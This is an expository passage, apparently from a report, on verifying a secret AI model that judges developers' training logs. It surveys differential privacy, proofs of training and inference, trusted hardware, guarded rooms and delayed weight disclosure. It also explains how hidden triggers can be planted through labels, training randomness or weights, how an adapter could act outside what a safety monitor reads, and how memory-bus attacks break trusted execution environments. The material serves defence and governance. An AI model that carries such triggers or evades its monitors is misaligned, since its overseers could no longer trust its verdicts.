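If version 2 memorises a training log, its verdicts on other logs could reveal something about the memorised one. Differential privacy limits this risk by requiring that adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability that training produces any particular model. The parameter ε sets the limit. At ε = 0.1, the probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.1, apart from a small allowance called δ.

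The usual method changes each training step in two ways. First, it limits each example's gradient to a maximum length, so that no single example has much influence. With a maximum of 1, for instance, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Second, it adds random noise to the average of these gradients.

An operator could skip the noise without anyone noticing, because the noise is secret. *Confidential-DPproof*, an early system, therefore certifies the privacy level that the training achieved. *VeriDP* proves the gradients, the shortening, the averaging and the noise separately for each step. According to figures that Xia and colleagues collected, this takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core for networks with up to 11.2 million parameters, whereas Llama 4 Maverick has about 36,000 times as many.

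*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) combines differential privacy with the gradient test. The trainer divides training into phases and proves that the gradient is small at the end of each one. A small gradient means the weights are close to that phase's optimum, and changing one record can move the optimum only a limited distance. Enough noise hides a movement of that size, so the trainer doesn't have to prove every step.

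### Does good training make a good inspector?

A proof of training can be valid even if the update is useless. If the manifest set the learning rate to zero, all 1,000 steps would be correct, but version 2 would be identical to version 1. The developers therefore have to judge whether the procedure makes sense before they agree to it.

A sensible training procedure can also produce a poor model. If 99.9% of the logs in the pool are compliant, a model that always answers "no violation" is right 99.9% of the time, and training may produce something close to that. The model may also miss kinds of violations that weren't included in the pool. Unlike a proof of training, testing version 2 on fresh logs can reveal such failures.

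The labels need as much care as the logs, because VFT's tree reveals whether a label was changed later but not whether it was right to begin with. If someone labels one developer's violations as "no violation", correct training will teach version 2 to overlook them. The developers' signatures on the root help only if the developers have checked the labels, and they may disagree about some of them. When another AI model writes the labels, its mistakes and biases can pass into version 2, along with traces of its training data.

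An approved pool, fixed quotas, a declared procedure and a joint seed give an operator much less room for tricks such as Luck and colleagues' forged training data. An auditor could get similar assurance by rerunning the training, but would then see the secret weights.

The proof covers only the training that turned version 1 into version 2. If version 1 learned from a stolen log, version 2 may retain what it learned even though the log isn't in the approved pool. The developers have version 1's weights but can't tell from them which data it was trained on. To rule this out, they would need a proof of version 1's training as well, or a new model trained from random starting weights on approved data. A short, correct update may also leave in place anything the operator deliberately built into version 1.

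## Hidden triggers and other properties that resist a formula

A model trained correctly on approved data can still be a poor inspector, so the developers may want to add broader promises to the specification. Some of these promises are hard or impossible to turn into proofs, for different reasons:

- "Version 2 reports only real violations" has no agreed formula. A proof would need an exact rule for which logs show a violation. If the parties had a rule that covered every case, they could run it on the logs and wouldn't need a neural network.
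- "No log that reports more than 10^25 operations ever gets 'no violation'" has an exact formula, but proving it for a large model costs too much. Exact checking is NP-hard even for a small region around one log. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that provers built on SMT, a general technique for checking logical formulas, stall on networks with billions of parameters.
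- "Version 2 flags every log that someone wrote to deceive it" becomes a formula only if something else, such as a second neural network, decides which logs are deceptive.

### Triggers that tests can't find

A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is a feature of an input that makes a model give the answer chosen by whoever planted it. A developer who had bribed the operator might get "no violation" for any log that names training runs in a certain way. Random tests would almost certainly miss this. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar hypothetical model that screens US tax returns with 90% accuracy. Its maker sells tax evaders a small change, such as a different abbreviation of their street address, that gets a fraudulent return approved.

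*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a trainer can give some models hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect, provided that digital signatures are secure and certain problems about lattices and large graphs are as hard as cryptographers believe. The result applies to any model if testers see only its answers, and to particular networks with one hidden layer if they also have the weights. The developers see at most version 2's answers, so the result for any model applies to them.

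*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extends the result to a class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power hardly helps the tester. Networks in this class must have a first layer of random weights that training never changes, which excludes ordinary language models.

These results also limit robustness certificates. If an efficient method certified most honestly trained networks of the affected kinds as robust, it would have to certify the tampered ones too, since otherwise it could be used to tell tampered networks from honest ones. An efficient method that never issues a false certificate can therefore certify almost none of the honest networks, at least for input changes as large as the trigger needs.

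In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, even honestly trained models contain the unusual inputs that a backdoor exploits, but nobody can find them efficiently. The trainer of a tampered model already knows one. The finished weights hardly reflect this difference, so the developers need evidence about how the operator made the model.

### Closing the routes into the model

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, lists six routes by which a trigger can enter a model. This table matches them with measures the developers could take:

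| Route | Measure for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Labels of planted training examples | The developers check the labels in the pool |
| Training examples crafted around the trigger | The developers vet the pool before the operator trains on it |
| The random numbers used in training | A joint coin toss, with a proof that the operator used the result |
| Direct changes to the weights | A proof of training |
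| A secret in the text that the model receives | The developers read the instructions that accompany each log |
| An outside program that the model consults | A proof of inference, which covers only the committed model |

Kaneko proved that a trigger planted only through labels can't be as secure as a cryptographic key. If 500 labelled examples are enough to teach version 2 the trigger, anyone else with 500 such examples can train a model to recognise it in the same way. If the pattern is too hard to learn from examples, version 2 won't learn it either. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no trigger that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't learn.

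But this argument assumes that the defender has examples with and without the trigger and knows which are which. The developers would have none until someone caught version 2 misbehaving.

The undetectable backdoors that survive inspection of the weights are planted by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The trainer otherwise follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply these numbers, that the trainer could prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers could generate them by coin tossing, provided at least one server is honest. They warn that these measures protect only a customer who already knows which training procedure to use. An operator who also designs the procedure could hide a weakness in it.

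Several papers limit the trainer's control over the randomness in training. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the previous block of a blockchain, so nobody can prepare for it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) builds publicly verifiable random numbers into zero-knowledge proofs of training, so the trainer can't choose which examples go into each step. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) computes the seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. The trainer can still try about 4.3 billion seeds, but can't set the starting weights directly.

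Choi and colleagues use statistical tests instead of zero-knowledge proofs, and their auditor sees the weights and the data. They say the tests can't yet detect inserted backdoors because a few added examples escape notice. A proof of every training step would catch those additions.

None of this helps if the operator planted a trigger in version 1 and the update started from its weights. The developers may be unable to find the trigger in those weights, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that some planted behaviour survives further training.

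### Removing a trigger without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that a defender can remove a trigger without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, and gets 15% of questions wrong at random. To find 37 + 45, a user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20, which is 57, and 45 − 20, which is 25. The user then asks for 57 + 25, which is 82. The program never receives 37 + 45, so an error planted there has no effect. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely.

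A similar method works for an inspector if the correct score is close to a weighted sum of the numbers in a log. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the space of possible logs. To score a log, the defender picks two random logs on a line with it and has version 2 score those instead. If they lie 3 and 5 units from the original log in the same direction and score 0.5 and 0.7, the score rises by 0.1 per unit, so the original log should score 0.2. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median, which a few planted answers can't move far.

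This process magnifies small errors. If version 2 had answered 0.51 and 0.69, the result would have been 0.24, an error four times as large. Under the basic theorem, errors can grow by a factor of 20 times the number of inputs. For a log of 100 numbers, version 2 would have to be accurate to 0.00005 on almost all logs to give a result accurate to 0.1. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a version with slower error growth for cases where the noise in the true scores is harmless.

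The operator could build this procedure into the inspector and prove each call to version 2, using random numbers from a joint coin toss. With 25 repetitions, each log would need 50 proofs of inference.

The method requires version 2 to be accurate on average, which the developers can test. Its main assumption is that the correct answers follow a simple pattern, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no such method works for every kind of data. The total computation in a log might follow a simple formula, but signs of deception in free text probably don't. An alternative is to add random noise to the log and take the most common verdict. This doesn't need a simple pattern, but it fails if the trigger controls every nearby log.

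*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some tasks in which a model generates content, identifying a malicious input is strictly harder than correcting the output with extra computation.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier form of detection, in which the defender only has to decide whether a given input is a trigger. One defence predicts the model's answer to that input from its answers to random inputs, repeats this with new samples and takes a vote. If the vote differs from the model's actual answer, the input is suspicious. This works for types of model that are easy to learn from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for a class that includes every reasonably small circuit.

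Christiano and colleagues also assume that the trigger is a random input. They note that planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger, as a corrupt operator presumably would.

### Using a second network as the definition

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a way to state properties that no simple formula captures. The parties train a "specification network" to recognise a concept and use its output in the formula. For example, they might require version 2 to output "violation" whenever the specification network classifies a log as one training run disguised as two. Checking this requires verifying both networks together, so the same size limits apply as for PANDA.

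The developers then have to trust the specification network. If it misses 2% of disguised runs, the proof doesn't cover them. If it wrongly classifies an honest log as a disguised run, version 2 must do the same, because otherwise the property is false and the operator can't prove it.

If the specification network is public, a developer can run draft logs through it and learn which ones version 2 has to flag, but if it is secret, the developers need assurance about two hidden networks. The approach seems most useful for narrow concepts that people can check by hand, such as whether two log entries refer to the same group of GPUs.

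### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proving much broader claims. It argues that safety-critical AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. The approach combines a world model, which describes how a system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both.

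Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people studied the threats directly. Andrew Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and is extremely sceptical that it will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

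Supporters reply that powerful AI systems may search infrastructure for every weakness, and that only a proof can rule out every attack of a given kind. A 2025 post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends the approach against both critics. In the comments, one reader calls the idea of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible". That reader likes the plan's runtime monitoring but points out that a real guarantee would make the monitoring unnecessary. Another agrees that most of the proposals are immature but thinks AI could help in practice by making ordinary software more secure.

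A more sweeping objection is that nobody can prove a superintelligent system safe, because computability theory shows that no method can decide the safety of every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, answers that proofs about particular programs remain possible. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

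Hatfield-Dodds's objection is stronger against some of the inspector's clauses than others. Clause (c) needs no world model because it compares two networks on a list of logs, but a promise to catch every large training run needs one because a developer can leave a run out of the logs.

### Properties that hold by design

For clause (a), the parties can limit the inspector's output and ignore its weights. The operator feeds two of version 2's scores into a small public program, which compares them and passes on either 0 or 1. Even if version 2 contains a trigger, this output can't carry a sentence from the log. The limit also still applies after every update.

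The parties also have to watch for other outputs that could leak information. If the operator published a verdict on each of the 98 pieces of a long log, version 2 could reveal 98 bits about the log, so the program should release only the combined verdict. If version 2 could choose which second of an hour its verdict appeared in, the delay could carry almost 12 more bits. Publishing verdicts at fixed times prevents this.

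A single bit can still do harm. Version 2 might answer "violation" whenever a developer used a particular confidential training method.

*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) applies the same principle inside a network. It considers a secret adapter for a public model, and a monitor that checks part of the model's internal state for signs of trouble. Suppose this state consists of three numbers and the monitor reads only the first two. An adapter that reads the third could respond to a trigger without the monitor detecting it. Statistical tests of the adapter don't help much, because honest adapters also use numbers that the monitor can't read.

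ServeGuard therefore requires the publisher to build an adapter that reads only what the monitor sees. Suppose the monitor's view is described by a matrix M that turns (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₁, x₂). The part of the adapter that reads the state, A, must equal CM for some secret C. If C is (2, −1), then A is (2, −1, 0), so x₃ has no effect. Every other C also gives a zero in the third place.

The publisher proves in zero knowledge that A = CM. In tests, producing a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds and checking one took at most 0.35 seconds. The proofs were about 6 KB. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, requiring A = CM had little effect on how well the adapters did ordinary tasks.

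This could suit an operator who made version 2 by adding an adapter to version 1, which the developers already have. But ServeGuard publishes the other half of the adapter, so the operator would need a different proof to keep the whole update secret. The certificate also doesn't rule out triggers that act through what the monitor measures. Dahlem and Vieira treat the choice of monitor as a declared assumption, so people still have to judge whether it measures the right things, as Hatfield-Dodds objects.

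### Verdicts that carry evidence

The developers can also protect themselves against false accusations by requiring evidence for each reported violation. Computer scientists call a program that supplies such evidence a certifying algorithm. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) define it in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* as a program that produces, with each answer, a witness that the user can check. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, they add that the user has to trust only the checker, which is usually much simpler than the program.

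In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn describes a program whose task amounts to dividing people into two teams with no rivals on the same team. The program outputs either the two teams or, if no such division exists, an odd number of people in a ring, each a rival of the next. If Ann, Bob and Cem are all rivals, for instance, two of them must be on the same team. Anyone can check either answer without understanding the program. Mehlhorn notes that the program's owner may keep it secret and publish only the checker.

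Suppose the agreement requires developers to report every run above 10^25 operations. To accuse a developer, version 2 would have to point to log entries showing, say, that 10,000 GPUs each performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 30 days on one run. A public program multiplies these figures, gets about 1.04 × 10^25 and confirms that the developer didn't report the run. The accusation counts only if this check succeeds. The operator can't invent entries because the developer has already committed to the log. If the log is accurate and the checker is correct, hidden triggers in version 2 couldn't make a false accusation pass the check.

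Publishing the entries would break clause (a), because they reveal more than one bit. The operator can show the entries to the accused developer and give the others a zero-knowledge proof that the committed log contains entries that break the rule. This proof needs only some hashing and arithmetic. The operator doesn't have to prove that version 2 found the entries, since the evidence is valid however it was found.

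The protection covers only violations that a public rule can describe. If a developer disguises one large run as ten small ones, the checker needs a rule for when several runs count as one. A strict rule will reject some true accusations, while a loose one may accept false ones.

Evidence for accusations doesn't reveal missed violations. In the team problem, every case has a witness for one answer or the other. A verdict of "no violation" has no comparable witness, because such a witness would have to rule out every way of hiding a violation in the log. If a public program could rule them all out, the parties could use it instead of version 2. A trigger can therefore still make version 2 overlook one developer's violations while it correctly reports everyone else's. The inspector would then treat developers unequally, contrary to clause (f), even though every accusation was true.

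The parties can reduce this risk by letting other inspectors submit evidence. Since every accusation must pass the same public check, extra inspectors don't add false accusations. If three inspectors each missed 10% of violations independently, only 0.1% of violations would escape all three. Inspectors trained on similar logs will probably miss many of the same violations, so the parties would do better to use inspectors from different operators.

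## Sealed evaluation environments and delayed disclosure

The developers could also get assurance about version 2 without a zero-knowledge proof. The operator could put the weights in a guarded room, a locked area of a processor or a neutral auditor's computer, where ordinary software would check them at close to normal speed. It could also publish the weights after version 2 is retired.

### A guarded room with three sets of computers

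The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, has published a design for rival states that want to check each other's data centres. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that neither side trusts chips supplied by the other. If the operator's servers used this system, it would work like this:

1. Devices called network taps sit on the cables between the servers and the outside world. They hash all the traffic, including version 2's weights when the operator loads them, every log and every verdict.
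2. Both sides receive the hashes over a split optical fibre. The operator recomputes them to make sure the taps send nothing else, and keeps the original data.
3. At any later date, the developers pick some of the hashes at random. Their request enters a sealed evaluation environment through a one-way link.
4. The operator supplies the data behind those hashes. Computers in the environment check the data against the hashes and run version 2 on the log again.
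5. The computers compare the result with the recorded verdict and check any other agreed rules.
6. If all the computers agree, the environment releases a disclosure in a fixed format. When nothing is wrong, this may be just the list of hashes that the developers picked.

The environment contains at least three small clusters of computers from different suppliers. The operator trusts one, the developers trust another, and a third party trusts a third. If one cluster gives a false result, its output won't match the others and nothing leaves the room. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same principle to the taps, where processors that are not trusted by both sides check each other's hashes. Both sides need to trust only simple parts such as fibre splitters, which are little more than fused strands of glass.

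The design also allows AI inspectors to work inside the environment. If version 2 did its normal work there, the fixed disclosure format would enforce clause (a), that only the verdict leaves. But version 2's weights would then be on a computer that the developers had chosen. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter, so the room needs guards, shielding and strict control of its cables. A cluster could also leak one bit by giving a deliberately wrong answer that blocks a disclosure, so the parties have to limit how many such faults they tolerate.

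Re-running a floating-point model exactly requires a record of the hardware type, the weights, the software, how the work was divided among processors, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has exactly re-run a model with 4 billion parameters. An operator who used an integer model from the start would avoid most of this record-keeping. A mismatch could still come from a hardware error, so the parties need a procedure for telling errors from cheating.

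Cankaya calls this repeated computation plan A. Plan B is to replace the guarded room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become good enough. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 GPUs could already dedicate 100 of them to proving randomly chosen answers at zkLLM's speed. A day without a failed proof would then show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% of all answers broke the rules. This assumes about 108 proofs per GPU per day. FlashProve, released five months later, can produce more than 9,000, but only for short texts and integer models.

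Nobody has built the complete system. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post about the design, stresses at Cankaya's request that many pieces still need extensive work.

 

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make rules for data-centre computation verifiable, partly through a shared data centre that both sides have checked.

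### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, where the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or change what happens. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it loaded there. That program can add fingerprints of version 2, the log and the verdict to the attestation.

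An open-source prototype called auditor in a box runs a language model inside a TEE. Two parties first sign a plan that lists the inputs, code, instructions to the model and permitted outputs. They then submit their encrypted data and receive only those outputs. In one example, an AI company wants to search a user's chat messages for misuse. A 31-billion-parameter model checks that the company's search instructions comply with a published policy, then applies them to the messages. Further steps check the result for personal data before the company sees it.

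Both parties have to trust the hardware and the model's judgement. The prototype uses a model with public weights so that both can examine it, but either party can also practise on its own copy until it finds a text that fools the model. Some developers may have done the same with version 1. Putting version 2 in the box would prevent this, but the developers would then have to trust a model they couldn't examine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one type of TEE, notes that attestation proves which code was loaded, not that the code is correct.

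#### Speed and secret tests

Trusted execution environments add far less computing overhead than zero-knowledge proofs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a slowdown of about 1.5% to 3% for a model with 229 billion parameters. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%, and badly configured systems lost 30% to 40% of their performance. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and their tests assumed that the hardware was secure.

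TEEs can also attest to training and test scores. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 examples. The run took 269 minutes, and recording and attesting it added about half a minute. For clause (e), on training data, this method adds much less time than proving each step with VeriLoRA.

A TEE can keep the test logs secret from the operator and the weights secret from the developers. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system in which the model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, which publishes only the score. With such a system, the developers could reuse the test logs for several versions, which a proof of evaluation doesn't allow. The operator would still learn a little about the logs from each published score, so the developers would eventually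 have to replace them.

The 2025 prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on a GPU without a TEE. Newer GPUs with built-in protection avoid most of the extra cost. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. But every extra TEE receives the secrets, and any one of them can leak the secrets if it is broken.

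#### Attacks that chip makers exclude

In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that insert a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both exploit how current processors encrypt memory, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who learns the encrypted values of 0 and 1 at one address, for example, can then tell which of them is stored there. Fixing this requires changes to processor hardware.

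Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this kind remain outside Intel's guarantees. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. AMD does sometimes go further than its guarantees require, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates against a different attack that also needs physical access. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers who developed the TEE.fail attack showed that it also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the main processor's TEE.

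These exclusions matter because the operator would normally host the machine. If the operator extracted the key that signs attestations, it could attest to any verdict. A developer hosting the machine could try to steal version 2's weights. A well-guarded, neutral data centre would make both attacks much harder, but everyone would have to trust its staff as well as the chip makers. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial chips to be secure against foreign governments or the chip makers' own, and therefore relies on several independent computers.

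### Re-running the training

An auditor can check a training run by repeating it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) calls such schemes "optimistic" because nobody has to produce a proof unless someone challenges the result.

During training, the trainer saves hashes of the weights at regular intervals and combines them in a Merkle tree. If a client suspects cheating, an auditor repeats the training and builds its own tree. If the roots differ, the two runs diverged, and the auditor and trainer find where by binary search, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 saved points. A judge can then repeat only the disputed interval to see who is right.

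For this to work, honest runs have to match exactly, even on different types of GPU. If one GPU computes 0.4999 and another 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1, and the difference spreads through the rest of training. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the trainer compute with extra precision and record which way it rounded in such close cases, so that the auditor can round the same way. This gave identical results on three types of GPU for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

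One honest auditor among several is enough to detect a false run. But every auditor needs the training data and ends up with the weights, so a developer could not audit the run without learning version 2. The operator would have to find an outsider whom both it and the developers trusted, or have the training repeated in a sealed environment.

### Publishing the weights later

Delayed disclosure requires only the commitment from the first section. The operator commits to version 2 before using it and publishes each verdict with a commitment to the log. When the operator retires version 2, it opens the model commitment by publishing the weights and the random number. The developers check the fingerprint and run version 2 on their old logs. If a verdict doesn't match, the operator used another model or changed the answer. This comparison is simple with an integer model.

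The operator has little extra work to do. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed about 27 seconds to hash a 15 GB model. At that rate, hashing the 232 GB of weights in FlashProve's tests would take about seven minutes. The developers would need roughly 20 minutes of GPU time to re-run 10 million tokens of logs, while FlashProve would need 25 hours to prove the verdicts.

With the weights, the developers can repeat old verdicts, count false alarms on as many compliant logs as they like, swap the names in logs, and search for trivial edits that flip a verdict. If the operator also publishes the training procedure and its random choices, the developers can repeat the training on the agreed pool. Cankaya points out that checking old records later also forces a cheat to anticipate what future software will be able to detect. Some hidden triggers may still escape every test of the weights.

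The drawback is the delay. If version 2 is in use for six months, a false accusation in its first week could stand for almost that long. The risk of getting caught may still deter the operator. Cankaya cites a rule from Aumann and Lindell, who study cheaters who want to avoid detection. Under this rule, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. A developer who re-runs all its logs will almost always find a changed verdict, whereas proving a small random sample of verdicts would usually miss it. The operator could also refuse to publish the weights or claim to have lost them, so it should pay a deposit or leave an encrypted copy with a neutral body.

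False "no violation" verdicts are harder to expose because the developer who benefited holds the log and has no reason to report the mismatch. The others can check the verdict only if the agreement requires developers to open their old logs too, or to send them to a sealed environment for a re-run.

Disclosing version 2 also weakens version 3 if version 3 is retrained from it, because developers can practise against the published weights, just as they used version 1 to prepare for version 2. The operator could wait until version 4 is in use before publishing version 2, but that lengthens the delay. Publication may also expose training logs that version 2 memorised.

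### Comparing the methods

The table assumes that the operator wants to keep version 2 secret while it is in use.

| Method | Whom the parties must trust | Cost | Largest model tested | When a fault comes to light | Clauses it can help with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Nobody, if the cryptography and software are sound | 70–95 times normal running for a verdict | 400 billion parameters for verdicts, 13 billion for scores and adapter training, 2.9 million for robustness | When the developers check the proof | (b), (c), (e); parts of (a), (d) and (f) |
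| Guarded room | Each side's own computers, plus guards and inspectors | Several re-runs of each sampled case, plus the building and staff | 4 billion for exact re-runs; no complete system | At the next random check | (a), (b), (c), (e); parts of (d) and (f) |
| TEE | The chip makers and whoever can open the machine | About 1–3% for verdicts, 10–13% for training | 397 billion | When the developers check the attestation | (a), (b), (c), (e); parts of (d) and (f) |
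| Re-running the training | An auditor who sees the data and weights | A second training run, with both runs 1.2–1.7 times slower | 117 million | After the second run | (e) |
| Delayed disclosure | Nobody, for a developer's own logs | Minutes of hashing, then ordinary re-runs | No fixed limit | After version 2 retires | (b), (c); parts of (d) and (f); (e) if the training details are public |

The guarded room and the TEE have an advantage for clause (a) because a sealed machine can keep the operator from ever reading a log. This protection depends on the room or the chip staying secure, and a leaked log can't be made secret again.

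For clause (d), on trivial changes, the operator could run CROWN directly inside a sealed machine. This would be much faster than PANDA because it avoids the cryptography, but it wouldn't make more properties checkable, and it still couldn't certify a large language model.

All five methods also need a specification. The guarded room needs rules for disclosure, the TEE needs a program, and an auditor needs a declared training procedure to repeat. Delayed disclosure is the most flexible because the developers can ask questions that nobody thought of when they signed the agreement. For example, they might find that version 2 was harsher on logs in one developer's file format. Whether that broke clause (f) would still depend on the agreed meaning of "singled out".
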